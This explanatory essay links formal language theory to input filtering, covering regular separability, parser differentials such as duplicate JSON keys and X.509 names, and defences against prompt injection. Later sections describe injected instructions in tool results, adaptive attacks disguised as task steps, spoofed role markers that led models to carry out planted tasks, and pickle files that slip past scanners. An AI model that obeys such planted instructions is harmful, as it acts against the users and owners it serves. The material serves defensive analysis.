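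JSON keys are unordered, so `{"item": "kettle", "size": 2}` and `{"size": 2, "item": "kettle"}` are the same object. An automaton that checks for required keys must therefore track which ones have already appeared. The stack doesn't help, because it stays the same between one simple field and the next. Ten required keys have 1,024 possible subsets, and each subset needs its own state because each is missing different keys. Each additional required key doubles that number.

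Bruyère and colleagues avoid this growth by building an automaton for one fixed order of keys, which can be exponentially smaller. Their algorithm then uses a graph computed from the automaton to accept the other orders. They learn the automaton by testing example documents rather than deriving it directly from the schema. The final check uses random documents, so the learned automaton may contain errors.

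Le Glaunec and colleagues instead use the stack to record which keys have been read. Their JSON automaton gives each open object's stack entry one bit per key in the schema. It sets a key's bit when it reads that key, and at the closing brace it checks whether all the required bits are set. An object with n numeric fields needs five states and n bits. Registers reduced the number of states in the HTML decoder in the same way.

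On the 15 datasets, Le Glaunec and colleagues' program used 65 to 557 times less memory than AJV, a popular validator that loads the whole document first, and ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast. The program's memory use depends on the depth of the document rather than its length. It does not yet support all of JSON Schema, including regular expressions on strings.

Deep nesting can also crash ordinary validators. With default settings on the test machine, AJV crashed on documents more than 5,000 levels deep, and the other conventional validators crashed beyond 20,000. A service that accepts untrusted documents has reason to limit depth even if it uses a stack.

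Some rules need more memory than the stack provides. Suppose the shop screens a note only if a later field marks it as coming from outside the company. A filter that reads the document as it arrives has to hold the note until it reaches that field. *Earliest query answering over streamed trees* (Gienieczko, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides about each piece as soon as every possible continuation of the document would lead to the same answer. For a fixed rule, the memory it needs grows with the current nesting depth and the number of undecided pieces. In the worst case, nearly the whole document can remain undecided until the end.

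### Filtering after parsing

Few developers need to build such automata, because standard parsers already use a stack. A parser turns the document into a tree of keys and values, so the filter can examine each string separately, along with its location. The kettle shop can run the same finite automaton for banned phrases on every `"note"` and skip every `"review"`, at any depth the parser supports. The parser also decodes character escapes, so the filter checks the characters they represent.

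DataFilter parses a document before filtering it, although its filter is a language model rather than a set of patterns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to delete injected instructions from text and copy the rest unchanged. It is meant for agents, in which a language model calls tools such as an email reader and reads the results. Tools often return JSON, and filtering the whole document as one string sometimes produced invalid JSON. DataFilter therefore parses the document, filters each key and value separately, and rebuilds the structure. The same procedure can be used for XML, HTML and YAML.

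On average across several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the protected models lost about 1 per cent of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. These figures measure the trained model and the parsing together, so they do not show how much the parsing contributes.

Parsing solves the problems of location and depth if the application and the filter read the document the same way. However, meaning may still be spread across several strings. In `{"colour": "red", "item": "kettle"}`, no single value contains "red kettle", but a model that reads the whole object can easily combine the two values. A string can also contain another JSON document, which the filter must parse separately.

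Parsing also does not determine what a string means, since the same sentence in the same field can be harmless for one request and an attack for another. The test data for DataFilter include an email titled "TODOs for the week", whose sentences are harmless commands. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained an early version that did not receive the user's request. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless text. The final version receives the request along with the data, so that it can identify which instructions belong there.

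*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a way to reduce the amount of free text. Before a tool runs, the language model specifies the expected data and their format. Afterwards, a model extracts only those data from the result. If the agent needs a date or a price, a strict format leaves almost no room for an injected instruction, and a regular expression can check many such formats exactly. But to summarize an email, the agent needs the body, which an attacker can write in.

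Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested DataFilter against a much stronger attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the injection with knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 100 per cent without any defence. Some of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step of the user's task.

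## Separating attacks from ordinary input with a regular expression

A filter only has to block every attack and pass every benign message. Most strings, such as random letters, are neither attacks nor messages that anyone would send, and the filter can block or pass these without doing harm. It therefore does not have to recognise the set of attacks exactly.

A language S separates a set X from a set Y if S contains every string in X and no string in Y. The two sets are regularly separable if some regular language separates X from Y. The order of the sets does not matter, because if S separates X from Y, the complement of S separates Y from X, and the complement of a regular language is also regular.

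### Counting with remainders

Suppose the attacks are the strings aⁿbⁿ and the benign messages are the strings aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. Neither set is regular, but a two-state automaton can separate them because the attacks have even length and the benign messages have odd length. Czerwiński and Lasota (2017) use this pair in *Regular Separability of One Counter Automata* to show how simple a separator can be. The automaton blocks every even-length string, including some that are in neither set, such as bbbb.

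If benign messages have one to five extra b's, an automaton can track the difference between the number of a's and b's modulo 6 and block a string when the remainder is 0. If the number of extra b's has no limit, no finite automaton works. An automaton with three states cannot distinguish three b's in a row from nine, just as it could not distinguish three copies of a tag from nine, so it gives the same result for a³b³, which is an attack, and a³b⁹, which is benign. The same argument works for any number of states.

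So no regular language separates aⁿbⁿ from its complement, since the complement contains all the strings with extra b's. This agrees with the earlier result that no pattern filter is exact for aⁿbⁿ, because exact filtering is the case of separation where every string is either an attack or benign.

### No general test for separability

Szymanski and Williams (1976), in *Noncanonical Extensions of Bottom-Up Parsing Techniques*, proved that no algorithm can take a context-free grammar for attacks and another for ordinary input and determine in every case whether a regular separator exists.

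Kopczyński (2018), in *Invisible pushdown languages*, a paper first circulated in 2015, sketches a proof. A configuration of a Turing machine is a complete record of its tape, its state and its position. Write a run of the machine as a list of 2k configurations, with every second one backwards, and put some a's at the end. Now define two languages whose strings all start from the same initial configuration:

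- In X, every odd-numbered configuration leads correctly to the next one, and the string ends in 2k a's.
- In Y, every even-numbered configuration leads correctly to the next one, and the string ends in k a's.

Both languages are context-free. A pushdown automaton can store one configuration on its stack and compare it with the next, which is why every second configuration is written backwards. The comparison empties the stack, so the automaton can check only every other step.

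If the Turing machine halts, a regular language separates X from Y. The machine has a single finite run, which a finite automaton can store in its states. The automaton compares the input with this run until it finds a mistake. A mistake after an odd-numbered configuration rules out X, and a mistake after an even-numbered one rules out Y. Only finitely many strings in the two languages contain no mistake, and the automaton can store those individually.

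If the machine never halts, it has correct runs of every length. After a correct run, only the number of a's distinguishes X from Y, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot always distinguish k from 2k. So the two languages are separable exactly when the machine halts, and an algorithm for separability would solve the halting problem. Checking whether X and Y overlap cannot decide separability, because they share no strings whether or not the machine halts.

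The question remains undecidable for many classes of simpler separators. Harry Hunt proved in *On the decidability of grammar problems* (1982) that separability of context-free languages is undecidable for any class of separators that includes all definite languages, as Czerwiński, Martens and colleagues explain in *A Characterization for Decidable Separability by Piecewise Testable Languages* (2017). In a definite language, a fixed number of opening characters determines whether a string belongs, apart from a finite list of exceptions. For example, a rule that blocks every message beginning with "red kettle" describes a definite language.

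Czerwiński and Lasota adapted Hunt's argument to automata whose only extra memory is a counter they can test for zero. The strings in their proof list the steps of a two-counter machine that always halts. One automaton checks the steps against the first counter, and the other against the second. If the machine accepts its input, the record of its run belongs to both languages, so no separator exists. If it rejects after n steps, the first n symbols are enough to separate the languages. An algorithm for separability could therefore settle every decidable problem within essentially one fixed memory bound, which a standard theorem of complexity theory rules out.

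Kopczyński's theorem covers visibly pushdown languages, such as sets of documents with opening and closing tags. An algorithm can determine whether two of these languages overlap, although no algorithm can do this for context-free languages in general. However, it is undecidable whether a regular language can separate two visibly pushdown languages.

The proof starts with two context-free languages and adds brackets that show how the grammar builds each string. It then allows extra, meaningless brackets almost anywhere. If a finite automaton separates the original languages, it can separate the new ones by ignoring the brackets. Conversely, any finite automaton that separates the new languages yields a separator for the original ones. Long runs of brackets eventually have the same effect on the automaton, so brackets can be added in a way that makes every gap between letters equivalent. On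 the resulting strings, the automaton's decision depends only on the letters.

Bojańczyk (2017), in *It Is Undecidable if Two Regular Tree Languages Can Be Separated*, restates the theorem in terms of XML. A regular tree language is a set of trees that a finite-state machine can recognise by working up from the leaves to the root. No algorithm can always determine whether a regular expression applied to the XML text can separate two such sets. Bojańczyk also extends the result to deterministic tree-walking automata, which move from node to node with a fixed number of memory states, so letting a finite-state filter move around a parsed document does not make the question decidable.

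A filter with a stack avoids the problem because it can recognise either visibly pushdown language exactly. It can therefore separate the two whenever they do not overlap, and an algorithm can check whether they overlap.

### Cases that an algorithm can decide

If two languages recognised with one counter can be separated by a regular expression, the remainder method plus exact counting of small numbers is enough to separate them. Czerwiński and Lasota approximate each language with a finite automaton that stores the counter exactly while it is below n, and only its remainder modulo n above that. The two languages are regularly separable if and only if their approximations share no string for some n. If the original machines cannot test their counters for zero, an algorithm can determine whether such an n exists, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

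In 2017 it was still open whether the same holds for several counters. *On the Separability Problem of VASS Reachability Languages* (2024) proves that it does, again for machines that cannot test for zero. The worst-case running time, however, grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

It can also be easier to decide whether a regular expression can separate two languages than whether one can recognise a language exactly. *Regular Separability of Parikh Automata* (2016) concerns finite automata that keep counts and check whether the counts meet an arithmetical condition. No algorithm can always determine whether the language of such an automaton is regular, but there is an algorithm that determines whether two of these languages have a regular separator.

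Hunt thought it unlikely that separability would be decidable where overlap is undecidable. *Regular Separability and Intersection Emptiness are Independent Problems* (2019) gives pairs of language classes for which this happens, and other pairs for which overlap is decidable but separability is not.

### Keywords in a given order

Czerwiński and colleagues showed that it is decidable whether two context-free languages can be separated by a piecewise testable language. A piecewise testable language combines finitely many rules with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule requires certain symbols to occur in a certain order, with anything in between. For example, Σ\*aΣ\*bΣ\* requires an a somewhere before a b.

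The rule "some a comes before some b" separates the strings aⁿbⁿ from the strings bⁿaⁿ, for n of at least 1. But no piecewise testable language, which is a Boolean combination of such rules, separates aⁿbⁿ from aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, even though an automaton with two states does. If no rule in the combination contains more than three symbols, then aaabbb and aaabbbb satisfy the same rules, so the language includes both or neither. The same argument works for any maximum rule length k, using aᵏbᵏ and aᵏbᵏ⁺¹.

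Czerwiński and colleagues proved that two languages cannot be separated in this way if and only if they share a pattern made of fixed pieces and stretches that can grow without limit. In the example, the pattern is a growing stretch of a's followed by a growing stretch of b's. An algorithm can search for a separator and a shared pattern at the same time, and one search must succeed. This does not conflict with Hunt's theorem, because some definite languages are not piecewise testable. For instance, no combination of these rules can check whether a string of a's and b's starts with a.

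The paper's rules resemble familiar keyword rules if each symbol stands for a whole word, although the paper is not about prompt filters. For example, a kettle shop could block messages in which "red" comes somewhere before "kettle", unless they also contain "toy". This rule catches "red enamel kettle", which a ban on the phrase "red kettle" would miss, but it also blocks "the red teapot arrived but my kettle did not".

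If the shop had context-free grammars for both permitted and forbidden messages, an algorithm could determine whether any combination of such rules would separate them. If none did, then for every limit on rule length, some forbidden message and some permitted one would contain the same keywords in the same orders, up to that limit. These rules generally can't express ordinary phrase bans, because they can't require two words to be adjacent.

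### A procedure that searches for separators

A program can find a regular expression that separates two context-free languages if one exists, even though the problem of deciding whether one exists is undecidable. An algorithm can check whether a given regular expression separates the two languages, so the program can try every expression in turn until one works. If there is no separator, the program may run forever.

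Gange, Navas and colleagues (2014), in *A Complete Refinement Procedure for Regular Separability of Context-Free Languages*, describe a less wasteful search. It starts with two regular languages, one containing X and the other containing Y, and repeats these steps:

1. If the two regular languages share no string, either of them gives a separator, and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, take a string w that they share. If w belongs to both X and Y, no separator exists.
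3. If w is missing from X or Y, remove it from the corresponding regular language, together with infinitely many similar strings.

To find similar strings, the procedure allows parts of w to repeat and checks that none of the resulting strings are in the original language. For example, let X be the language aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, approximated so far by a\*b\*, and let w be aab. The procedure can let the first a repeat, because no string in X has at least one a and exactly one b. It cannot let the b repeat, because the result would include aabbb, which is in X. It can then remove every string with at least one a and exactly one b from the approximation, rather than only aab.

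A greedy version of the procedure chooses one such generalisation at each step. A complete version removes all the largest ones together, and Gange and colleagues proved that it finds a separator whenever one exists.

They tested their program, Covenant, on twelve verification problems taken from small Erlang programs and Bluetooth drivers. The grammars describe what each thread and shared variable can do, and a string common to all of them represents a way for the program being checked to fail. Covenant solved each problem in under a second. An older tool, LCEGAR, took over an hour on some of them and reached the two-hour limit on three with one of its settings. But eleven of the twelve problems needed no refinement, so this experiment mostly tests the initial approximations.

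The team therefore added eleven pairs of artificial languages that did require refinement. Eight pairs overlapped, and the greedy version found a common string for each. The other three had separators, and the table gives the number of refinements and the time for each, starting either from all strings or from a closer approximation. In the table, wᴿ means w written backwards, and (ab)⁺ means one or more copies of ab.

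| Languages to separate | Greedy, from all strings | Complete, from all strings | Greedy, closer start | Complete, closer start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wcwᴿ and aⁿcbⁿ | 15 (0.02 s) | Over 60 s | 3 (0.01 s) | 3 (0.80 s) |
| aⁿcaⁿ and aⁿcbⁿ | 11 (0.01 s) | Over 60 s | 2 (0.01 s) | 2 (0.04 s) |
| wwᴿ(ab)⁺ and wwᴿ(ba)⁺ | 6 (0.01 s) | Over 60 s | 5 (0.01 s) | Over 60 s |

The greedy version solved all eleven pairs from either starting point. The complete version, despite its guarantee, ran out of time on five pairs from one starting point and three from the other. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. Gange and colleagues left out non-overlapping pairs that have no regular separator, and all three pairs in the table have very simple separators. For example, the final letter is enough to separate the pair in the last row.

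### From grammars to real messages

The undecidability theorems assume that someone has an exact description of both sets. Nobody has a grammar for all prompt injections or for all ordinary requests. Developers have finite collections of examples, and two finite collections with no string in common always have a regular separator, because a regular expression can list every string in one of them. A list of known attacks would miss new ones, and whether a more general expression works on new messages is an empirical question. If the same message can be harmless in one setting and an attack in another, the sets overlap, and no filter based only on the message can separate them.

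The theorems apply more directly to structured formats. A team with formal descriptions of two kinds of XML document might ask whether a regular expression can tell them apart. Kopczyński's theorem rules out a tool that answers this correctly for every such pair, but the team needs an answer for only one pair. Someone may find a separator by hand or prove that none exists, as with aⁿbⁿ and its complement. The pairs in the undecidability proof encode runs of a Turing machine among meaningless brackets, so they are little evidence of how hard it is to separate ordinary document types.

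The theorems also don't apply to a filter that is allowed to make mistakes. *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages* (Sin'ya, 2020) measures the mistakes as a share of all strings of a given length, as the length grows. Suppose a filter should block strings of correctly nested brackets, written with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. An automaton with 101 states can block every string in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of 101. It never misses a correctly nested string, and it wrongly blocks only about 1 per cent of long strings. Adding states reduces the error further.

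Palindromes, which read the same in both directions, are also easy to approximate. A filter can block any string whose first ten letters match its last ten in reverse. This blocks every palindrome of at least 20 letters and wrongly blocks about one in 1,024 long strings of a's and b's.

Other languages cannot be approximated this way at all. Any finite automaton that blocks every string with more a's than b's also blocks almost all long strings. Eisman and Ravikumar proved this, and Sin'ya generalised it.

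These percentages treat every string of a given length as equally likely, but real messages are a tiny and unusual selection of those strings. Correctly nested strings are so rare that a filter that passes everything also has an error rate close to zero, although it misses every string it was meant to block. For policies that no filter can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate and the distribution of use and adversary it applies to.

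## When the filter and the model read the same input differently

A filter that parses a document before checking it is reliable only if the application parses the document the same way. A parser differential is any difference in the structure or meaning that the two derive from the same document. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, lists parser differentials as one of two common patterns in input-handling bugs. The other is a check too weak for the format, such as a regular expression that tries to match nested brackets.

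### Duplicate names in JSON

Suppose the kettle shop bans "red kettle" in delivery notes and receives this document:

`{"note": "ring the bell", "note": "red kettle"}`

The name "note" occurs twice. If the filter's parser keeps the first value and the application's parser keeps the last, the check fails as follows:

1. The filter parses the document and gets one note, "ring the bell".
2. It finds no banned phrase and passes the document.
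3. The application parses the same document and gets one note, "red kettle".
4. The application acts on a note that the filter never examined.

The automaton for the banned phrase worked correctly, but it ran on the wrong string. A plain search of the raw text would have found the phrase here, although it could not have told notes from reviews.

Neither parser violates the JSON standards. RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON, says that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. It warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair. ECMA-404, a parallel standard, does not require unique names. In October 2025 a reader reported this as a contradiction between the two standards, but the report was rejected the next day, according to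 the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025).

Widely used software has disagreed in this way. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the database MySQL kept the first value for a repeated name and discarded the rest. A filter can avoid the problem by blocking any object that repeats a name, but this also blocks some harmless documents.

### Checking that two parsers agree

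*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that programs can exchange messages securely only if their parsers perform equivalent computations on them. A tool that could check whether any two parsers agree would therefore be useful, but whether one can exist depends on how expressive the format is.

A tool that checks whether two finite automata accept the same strings is easy to build. It intersects each automaton with the complement of the other, and the two are equivalent if both intersections are empty. The same method works for visibly pushdown automata, which Lampesberger (2013), in *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML*, uses to check XML.

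A deterministic context-free language is one that can be recognised by a pushdown automaton that never has a choice of moves. An algorithm can determine whether two such automata accept the same strings, a result first proved in 1997, but no algorithm can always determine whether one accepts every string the other does. For context-free languages in general, both questions are undecidable.

| Class of language | Do both accept the same strings? | Does one accept everything the other does? |
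|---|---|---|
| Regular | Decidable | Decidable |
| Visibly pushdown | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The standard proof of undecidability, like the separability proof, uses records of Turing machine runs. For any Turing machine and input, there is a context-free grammar for all strings that are *not* a correct record of the machine running until it halts. A pushdown automaton can recognise these strings by guessing where the mistake is and checking that one place. If the machine never halts, no correct record exists, so the grammar generates every string. An algorithm that could decide whether any two context-free grammars generate the same strings could compare this grammar with one for all strings, and so solve the halting problem.

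Sassaman and colleagues apply this to security monitors. A monitor placed in front of a vulnerable program has to read each input as the program will read it. Adding the monitor therefore replaces a hard problem of input validation with a hard problem of equivalence, which they call "hardly an improvement in the long run". Ptacek and Newsham had already shown in 1998 that an attacker could arrange network traffic so that a monitor and the computer it was protecting reassembled different contents from the same traffic.

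As with separability, however, someone may still be able to settle the question for two particular parsers. Developers can also avoid the question by using the same parser twice. Dejector, Patterson's 2005 defence against SQL injection, builds its checker from the PostgreSQL database's own grammar, while several rival tools used a different grammar from the database they protected. But Dejector works with only one version of the PostgreSQL parser.

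### The same strings with different trees

Two parsers can accept the same strings but assign them different structures. For example, one subtraction parser might group from the left and another from the right. Both accept 5 − 2 − 1, but the first parses it as (5 − 2) − 1, which is 2, and the second as 5 − (2 − 1), which is 4.

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, point out that it is decidable whether two context-free grammars produce the same trees, even when it is undecidable whether they accept the same strings. The method puts brackets around the right-hand side of every grammar rule. Writing n for any number, the subtraction grammars then produce different strings:

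- Grouping from the left gives [[[n] − n] − n].
- Grouping from the right gives [n − [n − [n]]].

The brackets record the parse tree and make the grammars deterministic, so an algorithm can compare them. This weakens the LangSec argument, because agreement on parse trees is closer to what security requires than agreement on which strings to accept.

Few parsers come with a grammar to compare. Ali and Smith found that programmers often scatter the parsing code through the program, and one parser they examined just called a text-search tool to look for a keyword. Comparing trees would also miss the duplicate notes above, because both parsers can build the same tree, with two notes in it, and differ only in which note they then store.

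### Names in X.509 certificates

The best-known parser differentials in the LangSec literature concern X.509, the standard format for certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a website's name and then signs a certificate containing that name. Later, a browser reads the name from the certificate to decide whether to trust the site. The system is secure only if the authority and the browser read the same name.

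Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman had reason to expect X.509 implementations to disagree. X.509 uses a notation called ASN.1, which needs a context-sensitive parser, and its specification is poorly suited to generating parsers automatically, so programmers had written them by hand. The team gave the same unusual certificates to several implementations and compared the results.

Sassaman and colleagues describe two of the disagreements:

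- **Where a name ends.** Some software stores a string together with its length, so the string can contain any character. Other software treats the null character, which has the code number 0, as the end of the string. When a name had a null character in the middle, some programs read all of it and others only the first part.
- **Which name counts.** When a certificate contained several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first. Internet Explorer also accepted later ones, and Firefox accepted a wildcard that stood for every website.

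In both cases, an authority could correctly verify one name while a browser trusted the certificate for another. The repeated names are the same problem as the two delivery notes. Undecidability helps explain why nobody had a general tool that would have found such bugs earlier. It does not directly explain either bug, since a programmer who knew about the null character could have handled it correctly.

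### Eighteen differentials and their causes

Ali and Smith trace 18 known cases to their causes. The table puts each case under the heading where Ali and Smith discuss it, although some cases have several causes.

| Main cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programming errors | 3 | Two Android programs read the same length field, one as a signed number and the other as unsigned |
| Unclear end of a field | 3 | Programs disagree about null characters in X.509 names |
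| One format inside another | 1 | Two programs in Zoom's chat system split malformed text into characters differently and so found different XML tags |
| Different canonical forms | 1 | Two web servers simplify the same address differently |
| Ignored meaning | 1 | A proxy ignores a header that the server behind it obeys |
| Repeated names | 4 | JSON parsers choose different values |
| Misreading by people | 4 | A file name looks like part of a program's own message |
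| Ambiguous specification | 1 | Email programs disagree about underscores in host names |

The cases were chosen to illustrate the causes, so the counts do not show how common each cause is. But they show that defining a parser differential as two parsers building different trees from the same valid input is too narrow. The malformed text in Zoom's system was invalid input that both parsers should have rejected.

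Tolerant parsers of this kind follow Postel's law, an old piece of internet advice: "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues object that this helps programs work together but makes parsing less consistent. Strict parsers would prevent the differentials that depend on invalid input, but not the one in the JSON example, because the document with two notes is valid.

*Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Dartmouth College, surveys these patterns and presents a new fuzzing method for finding parser differentials. A fuzzer is a program that generates many test inputs and looks for unexpected behaviour.

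### Scanners for model files

In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) tested Python's pickle format, which many people use to share machine learning models. The format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and a malicious file can use these instructions to run any code. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, therefore scans pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones.

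Pickle has no official specification. Python includes two programs that load pickle files, one written in Python and one in C, and a third that only lists the instructions in a file. All the public scanners that Applegate and Kellas knew of rely on the third program, so they read a file with different code from the code that loads it.

PickleFuzzer generates valid files from a grammar that Applegate and Kellas worked out by studying the three programs. It gives each file to all three and records whether any of them reports an error. For the two loaders, it also compares their memory afterwards. When a test file tries to import other code, PickleFuzzer substitutes a harmless stand-in so every test runs under the same conditions.

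A week of testing produced over 42 million files that caused disagreements, but only 13 distinct discrepancies. The fuzzer found all 13 within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more. Of the 14, the C loader differed from the others in nine, the listing program in four, and the Python loader in one.

Four of the 14 discrepancies were critical because they let a malicious file get past a scanner. In each, the listing program reported an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. A scanner that blocked every file it could not parse would have stopped these files, but also harmless ones that cause the same errors. Applegate and Kellas had reported all the discrepancies to the Python Software Foundation by the time they presented their paper at the LangSec workshop in May 2026. The paper lists six as fixed, including three of the four critical ones.

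Unlike an equivalence proof, a fuzzer cannot show that no differences remain. An experienced researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code also found 14 discrepancies. Ten were the same as PickleFuzzer's, and PickleFuzzer had missed the other four.

### The language model as a reader

When a filter protects a language model, the model is the second reader. If an application gives the model the raw JSON from the first example, the model receives both notes and can use either or both. It also receives text that a parser would normally discard, such as XML comments.

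Developers can inspect a JSON parser's code to find out which value it keeps. A language model has no published grammar, and its developers did not write rules for how it should interpret each sentence. Its response depends on billions of numbers set during training. The model has no separate parser that a filter could reuse, as Dejector could reuse the database's parser.

In the closest cases in Ali and Smith's survey, the second reader is a person. In one, an attacker gave an attached file a name that read like part of a PDF reader's own warning. The program recorded exactly where the file name began and ended, but a person reading the warning on screen could easily think all of it came from the program. A language model is in a similar position when an application inserts an email into its prompt.

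David C compares this with SQL injection, which has existed for nearly 30 years. It peaked around 2010 and is now rare, largely because developers adopted safer defaults and better methods such as parameterised queries.

According to David C, developers can make attacks harder even without such a method for language models, for example by training a model to prioritize certain instructions or by putting outside text between XML tags. A parser treats the tags as a strict boundary, but a model processes them as additional tokens that make some responses more likely than others.

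David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that they may never fully prevent prompt injection and will have to limit the damage instead. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof that a model with an enforced boundary is impossible.

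### Differences in token boundaries

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser follows exact rules to divide it into tokens. Two tokenisers can divide the same text differently, and Nidhögg proved in October 2026 that an algorithm can find such differences for a broad class of tokenisers.

The theorem covers tokenisers that always take the longest match from a regular set of permitted tokens. For example, one tokeniser might permit "tea", "pot" and "teapot", and another only "tea" and "pot". On the input "teapot", the first produces one token and the second produces two.

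Nidhögg's method uses an automaton to check proposed token boundaries. From each proposed boundary, the automaton searches for every permitted token, continuing past the next proposed boundary. Suppose the first tokeniser's input is "teapot" and someone proposes a boundary after "tea". The automaton finds two permitted tokens, "tea" and "teapot". Since the tokeniser would have taken the longer match, the automaton rejects the boundary.

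The method compares two tokenisers by running one such automaton for each on the same input and recording whether their boundaries ever differ. The combined automaton has finitely many states, so an algorithm can search all of them and either prove that the boundaries always agree or return an input on which they differ. A second search checks for an input that only one tokeniser can divide completely. That search can need exponentially more states, because it has to rule out every possible set of boundaries for the other tokeniser.

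Nidhögg applied the method to two sets of tokens for a C-like programming language that differed only in how they treated white space. The shortest input that the two tokenisers split differently was a space followed by a line break, which was a single token in one and two tokens in the other.

Many language models use tokenisers that the theorem does not cover. Byte-pair encoding, the method behind GPT-2's tokeniser, joins neighbouring pieces of text according to a ranked list. If the list ranks joining b and c above joining a and b, the tokeniser divides abc into a and bc. A tokeniser with the same tokens that takes the longest match from the left divides abc into ab and c. The theorem also compares only where tokens begin and end. If two programs both read "if" as one token, but one labels it a keyword and the other a name, the method would report no difference.

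A difference in token boundaries is often harmless for a pattern filter. If the tokens spell out the same characters the filter read, nothing is hidden from a regular expression. The boundaries are more likely to matter when the filter is a model with a different tokeniser.

No similar check exists for how a language model interprets the tokens. Nidhögg's method compares two exact lists of boundaries, whereas a language model produces a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities don't mark which sentences are instructions and which are data, so there is no structure to compare with the filter's.

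A length limit again leaves finitely many inputs to test, so undecidability is not the obstacle. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens, which is too many to test. Even a complete list of the model's responses would not show which ones followed an injected instruction, because that depends on what the owner and user wanted. Amer and colleagues can define an exact guard because they assume the set of forbidden strings is already fixed.

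### Rewriting the document in one form

Developers can prevent many differences in how ordinary parsers read a document by rewriting it first. A program parses the document once, discards the original text, and writes a new document in a canonical form, which allows only one way to write each value. The filter and the application then both read the new document.

In the kettle shop's case, a program that keeps the last value would write `{"note":"red kettle"}`, and the filter would block it. A program that keeps the first value would write `{"note":"ring the bell"}`, which is also what the application would receive. Either choice is safe because only one note remains. The canonical form also standardizes spacing, the order of names and character escapes.

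This is a strong defence against differentials such as duplicate names, but the program that writes the new document has to preserve every distinction that matters. Ali and Smith describe how OpenSSL treated leading zeros as significant when it parsed certain identifiers in certificates, but left them out when it wrote the identifiers as text. Programs that read the text therefore could not distinguish identifiers that differed only in their leading zeros.

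Problems can also return if a later program rewrites the document again. In a 2020 vulnerability in equipment from F5 Networks, two web servers each converted addresses to a canonical form. The server in front kept any text after a semicolon, but the server behind it removed that text up to the next slash, so the first server approved one address and the second acted on another.

Two programs can act differently even when they parse the whole input the same way. In GitLab's software, a proxy was supposed to rewrite one type of web request before passing it on. The server behind the proxy let a header change a request's type, but the proxy ignored that header. Converting requests to a canonical form would not have fixed this, because the canonical form would have kept the header.

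Converting a document to canonical form also leaves the wording of each string unchanged. Every JSON parser reads `{"note":"ring the bell"}` as one note with the text "ring the bell". The customer meant this as a request to the courier, but a language model that controls a smart doorbell might ring it.

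## Role-play and other attacks defined by meaning

A role-play attack asks a language model to speak or act as someone else to get it to do something its policy forbids. Some attacks also imitate the markers that separate speakers in the model's input. A pattern filter can find exact copies of these markers because there are only finitely many. But the persona or story is ordinary prose with no fixed form, and whether it is an attack depends on its meaning and what it leads the model to do.

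### Role markers

An application that sends a chat to a model first joins all the messages into one text. A set of formatting rules, called the chat template, marks where each message begins and ends and gives its role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern templates mark the boundaries with special tokens that only the template can insert. If a user types the characters that spell a special token, the tokeniser produces several ordinary tokens instead.

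Even a finite automaton can therefore keep track of roles easily. It stores the current role and changes it only when it reads a special token followed by a role name. Edelman and colleagues note that two layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could do the same.

Trained models often follow planted instructions that look like a user's message. Edelman and colleagues inserted text into tool results and made it imitate both the markers and the style of a user's message. In simple tests with email, calendars and similar tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task 72.5 per cent of the time, and every other model did so more than 95 per cent of the time. In a test based on AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8 per cent of the planted tasks, compared with 49.8 per cent of the same tasks when the user asked for them directly.

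These tests passed the planted text to the model unchanged. A real tool can filter or escape it first. Pattern filters are well suited to that job because the exact markers form a finite list, so a finite automaton can find them all. A finite transducer can escape them by substituting a code for a character that every marker contains. Escaping is safer than deleting, because a deletion can join the pieces of another marker. For example, if the marker were ab, deleting it once from aabb would leave ab.

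However, models also respond to imitations that differ from their own markers. To stop these too, a filter would have to list everything a particular model treats as a marker, which depends on the model's training and not on the template.

### Personas and stories

The kettle shop could block phrases that often introduce role-play, such as "pretend to be". The filter would then block "My son likes to pretend to be a kettle" and pass "You're a retired sea captain. Which kettle would you take on a voyage?", though neither message is an attack. Role-play has many ordinary uses, such as a language learner asking a model to play a waiter. The shop only wants to stop role-play that leads to a forbidden answer, and no list of opening phrases describes that.

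The same words can also be an instruction in one context and data in another. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Calculate 24 plus 76". The sentence is an instruction when it follows "Execute this request:". When it follows "Summarize this note:", it is data, with or without quotation marks around it.

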